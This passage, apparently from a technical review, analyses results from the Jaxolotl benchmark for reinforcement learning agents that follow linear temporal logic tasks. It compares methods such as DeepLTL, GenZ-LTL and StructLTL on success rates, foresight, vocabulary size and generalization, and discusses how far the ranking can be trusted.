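In most reinforcement learning benchmarks, researchers train a separate policy for each task. Here one policy attempts every formula, so its scores are related. If a training run happens to produce an agent that steers badly, the agent will do worse on all ten formulas. Jackermeier and colleagues therefore average each policy's scores over the formulas first, and treat the ten averages as the data. The 95% confidence interval is

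z̄ ± t · s / √S,

where z̄ is the mean of the policies' averages, s their standard deviation and S the number of policies. With ten policies, t is 2.262.

In a made-up example, eight policies average 0.95 and two average 0.45. The mean is 0.85 and the standard deviation is 0.21, so the interval is 0.85 ± 0.15. If each policy does equally well on every formula, treating the 100 combinations of policy and formula as independent results shrinks the interval to about 0.85 ± 0.04, even though nobody has trained any more agents.

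Running more test episodes would hardly help either. Each policy attempts each of ten formulas 512 times, for a total of 5,120 attempts. Chance in those attempts adds a standard error of at most 0.7 percentage points to a policy's average. Nearly all of the remaining uncertainty comes from differences between training runs.

Some researchers prefer a median, or a mean that leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the scores, because a few extreme results can't distort either one. Jackermeier and colleagues use the ordinary mean so that the hardest formulas still count. In LetterWorld, for example, DeepLTL's mean over the ten formulas is 0.87 and its median is about 0.96. The median would be the same even if DeepLTL had never satisfied its four hardest formulas.

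The intervals describe what would happen if someone retrained the agents and tested them on the same formulas. They don't cover performance on other formulas, which matters for judging how well the agents generalize.

### Success on finite tasks

The table gives average success rates. In LetterWorld and ZoneEnv, every interval is within 0.03 of the mean.

| Method | LetterWorld | ZoneEnv | Robot arm | Warehouse |
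|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.04 ± 0.01 | 0.34 ± 0.09 |
| GCRL-LTL | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.55 ± 0.27 | not applicable |
| DeepLTL | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.51 ± 0.17 | 0.80 ± 0.09 |
| GenZ-LTL, reduced observations | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 ± 0.00 | not applicable |
| GenZ-LTL, full observations | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.45 ± 0.22 | 0.84 ± 0.12 |
| SemLTL | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.51 ± 0.05 | 0.83 ± 0.04 |
| StructLTL | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.94 ± 0.00 | 0.96 ± 0.01 |

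These results help to separate the effects of GenZ-LTL's two ideas, its safety constraint and its reduced observations. In ZoneEnv, the version with full observations did about as well as StructLTL, and reducing the observations added only four percentage points. On the arm, the reduction added 55 percentage points. Without the reduction, the arm's policy must learn which of eight sets of readings belongs to which colour.

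The wide intervals on the arm mean that training often failed. An interval of ±0.27 over ten runs corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.38. A success rate can vary that much only if some GCRL-LTL agents nearly always succeeded and others hardly ever did. StructLTL's runs all ended close to 0.94.

StructLTL's lead over DeepLTL is harder to explain on the arm than in Warehouse. StructLTL's Boolean formulas help when several propositions are true at once, but the spheres don't overlap, so at most one colour proposition is true at a time. The formula "cyan or pink" therefore carries the same information as a set containing the two colours. The advantage may come from another part of StructLTL, such as the attention mechanism that replaces DeepLTL's recurrent network. Jaxolotl's modular code would make it easy to swap these parts one at a time, but the published comparison covers only complete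 methods.

On the arm, DeepLTL did worse on a short formula with colours to avoid than on two longer formulas, so length was not its main difficulty. It succeeded on 50% of attempts at the short formula, which had only two visits, each with colours to avoid on the way. It succeeded on 76% of attempts at a formula with six visits and nothing to avoid, and on 58% of attempts at a sequence of eight.

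### Repeating and staying

For infinite tasks, Jackermeier and colleagues count how often the agent completes an accepting loop of the automaton in one episode. When the task is to stay somewhere, each step spent there usually counts as a loop, so the counts are much higher. LTL2Action can't do infinite tasks.

| Method | LetterWorld, repeat | ZoneEnv, repeat | Arm, repeat | Warehouse, repeat | ZoneEnv, stay | Warehouse, stay |
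|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCRL-LTL | 8.0 | 5.7 | 8.1 | – | 30 | – |
| DeepLTL | 5.3 | 3.0 | 4.8 | 2.6 | 540 | 618 |
| GenZ-LTL, reduced | 8.2 | 6.5 | 35.0 | – | 492 | – |
| GenZ-LTL, full | 5.6 | 5.0 | 5.1 | 2.2 | 322 | 103 |
| SemLTL | 4.2 | 2.6 | 13.6 | 0.2 | 533 | 674 |
| StructLTL | 5.5 | 3.7 | 15.3 | 3.1 | 573 | 810 |

GenZ-LTL with reduced observations was the best at repeating, and StructLTL was the best at staying. GCRL-LTL trains its agent only to reach a colour, not to stay in it, which would explain why the agent stayed for so few steps.

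The results on the repeating tasks also reverse those of Jackermeier and Abate, whose DeepLTL agent always completed more loops than GCRL-LTL. Jaxolotl includes one of their tasks with the colours renamed, in which the agent must visit three colours forever without touching the fourth. On this task, DeepLTL completed 2.3 loops and GCRL-LTL 4.5. The implementation or its settings must matter more here than the difference between the two methods.

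The protocol counts only successes and loops, so it doesn't show how often agents broke avoid clauses or how often they were too slow. SpecRLBench gives more information about these failures.

### When the last subgoal decides the first move

Like the locked doors in LTL2Action's small grid world, Jaxolotl's conveyor test punishes an agent that looks only at its current subgoal. At the first step, the agent enters one of two one-way conveyor belts, which lead to rooms A and B. Its task is a sequence of k subgoals:

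F (p₁ ∧ F (p₂ ∧ … ∧ F pₖ)).

The first k − 1 subgoals lie in order along both belts. The last is equally likely to be a, which is only in room A, or b, which is only in room B. If k is 32, the agent has to choose its belt based on the last subgoal, which comes after 31 others.

The success rates of GenZ-LTL and GCRL-LTL dropped to 50%, the same as an agent that always takes the same belt, as soon as there was more than one subgoal. GCRL-LTL's planner examines the whole sequence but passes only "reach p₁" to the policy, and p₁ is on both belts. The methods whose policies receive the whole task generally kept high success rates up to 32 subgoals.

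The result shows that these policies can use information about a distant subgoal, but not that they can do so for unfamiliar formulas. Jackermeier and colleagues trained separate agents for each k, and those agents presumably practised both tasks of that length, one ending in a and the other in b. They also gave LTL2Action's graph network 2k + 1 rounds for this test. With the usual eight rounds, the last subgoal could not have influenced the first move in sequences of more than four subgoals.

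SemLTL's list of numbers makes distant subgoals unusually easy to find. Some of the numbers measure how much each assignment would advance the task. To compute them, the program treats each outermost temporal part of the formula as a true-or-false variable and finds the share of combinations that make the formula true. Each assignment's number is the change it would make to that share. F red ∧ FG yellow has two such parts, which must both be true, so its value is 1/4. Once the agent has visited red, only FG yellow is left, and the value rises to 1/2, so red gets +0.25. Visiting yellow first changes nothing, so yellow gets 0.

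With these numbers alone, the agent would be myopic, so Abate and colleagues added numbers for pairs of propositions (p, q), which measure how much the task will depend on q after the agent has reached p. The program ignores the order of the rest of the task when it computes them. In the conveyor task, the number linking p₁ to the last subgoal is therefore as large for k = 32 as for k = 2. In Abate and colleagues' own two-subgoal version of the test, SemLTL learned to choose the right belt every time with the pairwise numbers, but succeeded only half the time without them.

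An agent can have the information and still fail to learn the task. In the original ConveyorWorld, the agent first has to find the belts and then search a room for each subgoal in order, and it gets no reward until it has visited them all. Every non-myopic method got much worse there as k increased. Jackermeier and colleagues observed that in some runs the agent learned the task perfectly, in others it settled for always entering the same room, and in the rest it never learned to earn any reward. An average success rate of 50% could therefore come from ten agents that always pick the same room, or from five perfect agents and five that never earn any reward.

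The version of ZoneEnv in which entering purple removes every green zone tests foresight with continuous controls. These are the success rates over its ten formulas:

| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| StructLTL | 92.7% |
| DeepLTL | 83.6% |
| GenZ-LTL | 70.0% |
| SemLTL | 67.5% |
| GCRL-LTL | 66.9% |
| LTL2Action | 44.2% |

SemLTL receives the whole task but still did no better than the myopic methods. Jackermeier and colleagues conclude that a policy must also learn to use the information it receives about later subgoals. That seems right, but SemLTL was also weaker in the ordinary ZoneEnv, so myopia may not explain all of its failures.

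A rough calculation separates the two causes. In five of the ten formulas, such as F purple ∧ F green ∧ F yellow ∧ F red, the agent can make the rest of the task impossible by choosing purple too early. If SemLTL succeeded on 83% of attempts at the other five, where this mistake isn't possible, as it did in the ordinary ZoneEnv, it must have succeeded on only about 52% of attempts at the five that require foresight, which is close to choosing the order at random. The same calculation gives about 75% for DeepLTL and 90% for StructLTL.

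### More colours in training, the same test

Jackermeier and colleagues measured how a larger vocabulary affects the methods by training them on the arm with between 8 and 12 colours. The test formulas always used the same eight colours, so the tasks did not get harder and no colour was new at test time.

Every method got worse as the number of colours grew, except GenZ-LTL with reduced observations. GCRL-LTL and GenZ-LTL with full observations had lost most of their success by 11 colours. Up to nine colours, StructLTL was the strongest of the methods without observation reduction, but it declined sharply after that.

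Jackermeier and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to grounding, which means learning which part of the observation belongs to which proposition. This problem affects myopic methods too, so unfamiliar sequences can't fully explain the decline. Methods that look ahead must also handle an exponentially growing number of possible sequences. GenZ-LTL's observation reduction removes the grounding problem.

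Another possible reason is that all the agents trained for 200 million steps, however many colours there were. Each subgoal has one colour to reach and any set of the others to avoid, so there are 8 × 2⁷ = 1,024 subgoals with eight colours and 12 × 2¹¹ = 24,576 with twelve. Training episodes last at most 200 steps, so each agent had at least a million episodes. That is enough for roughly 1,000 attempts at each subgoal with eight colours, but only about 40 with twelve. Longer training might therefore recover some of the lost performance. Repeating the experiment with more training steps for larger vocabularies would show how much.

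### How many of the test formulas were new?

Jaxolotl has no separate scores for in-distribution and out-of-distribution formulas. Jackermeier and colleagues took many of the formulas from earlier papers and wrote others by hand, and they acknowledge that the results may depend on this choice. They give the exact training stages only in the code, but say that their curricula closely follow the originals where these exist. The ten LetterWorld formulas can therefore be compared with the limits of DeepLTL's original curriculum, which are three steps, two letters to reach and three to avoid. The table gives the fewest visits needed to satisfy each formula. The GenZ-LTL column is for reduced observations.

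| Formula | Visits | Within the limits? | LTL2Action | GCRL-LTL | DeepLTL | GenZ-LTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F d ∧ (¬f U (d ∧ F b)) | 2 | Yes | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| F ((a ∨ l) ∧ (a ⇒ (¬b U (c ∧ F d))) ∧ (l ⇒ F g)) | 2 | Yes | 0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| F (a ∧ (¬b U c)) ∧ F d | 3 | Yes | 0.62 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| ¬a U (b ∧ (¬c U (d ∧ (¬e U f)))) | 3 | Yes | 0.52 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
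| F ((a ∨ c ∨ j) ∧ F b) ∧ F (c ∧ F d) ∧ F k | 4 | No | 0.45 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Visit a, b, c, d, e, f, g and h in order | 8 | No | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Visit a, e, i and d in order, never k or l | 4 | No | 0.02 | 0.92 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Visit i, e, a, k, g and c in order, never l | 6 | No | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| ¬(b ∨ d ∨ f ∨ h ∨ j) U (l ∧ F ((a ∨ k) ∧ (a ⇒ F c))) | 2 | No | 0.27 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
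| G ¬(a ∨ b ∨ c ∨ d) ∧ G (h ⇒ (¬f U g)) ∧ F g ∧ F (h ∧ F i) | 3 | No | 0.00 | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.97 |

DeepLTL averaged 98% on the four formulas within the limits and about 80% on the six outside them. GCRL-LTL also fell, from 99% to 91%, although its policy only ever receives one proposition at a time. So roughly half of DeepLTL's drop can be explained without unfamiliar sequences.

Length alone did not hurt DeepLTL's performance. It nearly always completed eight visits when nothing was forbidden, but it succeeded on only 79% of attempts at six visits when one letter was forbidden throughout. All four formulas with success rates below 80% forbid something permanently or forbid at least five letters at once.

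Strictly speaking, no finite path can satisfy "never l", because the agent could still touch l later. If the evaluation requires the agent to avoid l until the episode ends, these tasks last longer than one would expect from the number of visits. DeepLTL may also need a much larger reach set than any in its curriculum to represent "anything but l from now on", and SpecRLBench found that larger reach sets lowered DeepLTL's success.

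The pattern is even clearer for LTL2Action, which did best on the longest sequence, a formula that repeats a single operator. It almost never satisfied the three formulas with a permanent avoid clause, although one of them requires only three visits. Its training tasks are sequences of visits, with or without something to avoid on the way, so they probably never included the operator G. If so, it failed to generalize to a new structure, because the syntax tree contained a symbol it was not trained on. Methods that first translate the formula receive the same prohibition as an ordinary avoid set.

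The suite provides less evidence about very large formulas, and handling these is SemLTL's main selling point. DeepLTL searches all paths through the automaton before it moves, and Abate and colleagues show that an automaton with |Q| states can have up to about e · |Q|! of them. For ten states, that is nearly ten million. On one family of LetterWorld tasks, with 1,072 states on average, DeepLTL failed to choose its first action within ten minutes. SemLTL succeeded on 91% of attempts and LTL2Action on 12%. These tasks are easier than their size suggests, because the agent needs to complete only one of six alternative four-step sequences. SemLTL built about seven states per attempt. Still, a policy that generalizes well doesn't help if the agent can't start, and a ranking based on smaller formulas won't reveal this problem.

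### How far to trust the ranking

Sharing code removes many differences between methods, but it makes every result depend on one team's implementation. The check against the original code covered only ZoneEnv. On the robot arm, Guo and colleagues had reported success rates of 95 to 98% for DeepLTL and 82 to 90% for GCRL-LTL, compared with 51% and 55% in Jaxolotl. The formulas and training settings differ, so both sets of numbers may be correct. Until someone runs both implementations on the same formulas, the conclusion that DeepLTL struggles on a robot arm applies only to Jaxolotl's version of the task.

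A Warehouse formula shows how large such differences can be. The task is to pick up a crate and put it down in region B without dropping it on the way. GenZ-LTL with full observations succeeded on 6% of attempts in the StructLTL paper (Jackermeier et al.) and 97% in Jaxolotl. Both papers used the same formula and trained the agents ten times for 200 million steps. More training runs would not have exposed this problem, since the published intervals are only about ±5 percentage points in one paper and ±2 in the other.

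The three people who built Jaxolotl also helped to develop four of the methods in this field: DeepLTL, the Boolean-formula agent tested in ChessWorld, its successor StructLTL, and SemLTL. Three of these are among the six methods in the benchmark. Warehouse and the zone test with disappearing colours come from the StructLTL paper, and they suit StructLTL because Warehouse has combinations of propositions and the zone test rewards looking ahead. Even so, GenZ-LTL, which comes from the group behind SpecRLBench, has the highest success rate in all three environments where its observation reduction applies, and the team's own SemLTL is often near the bottom.
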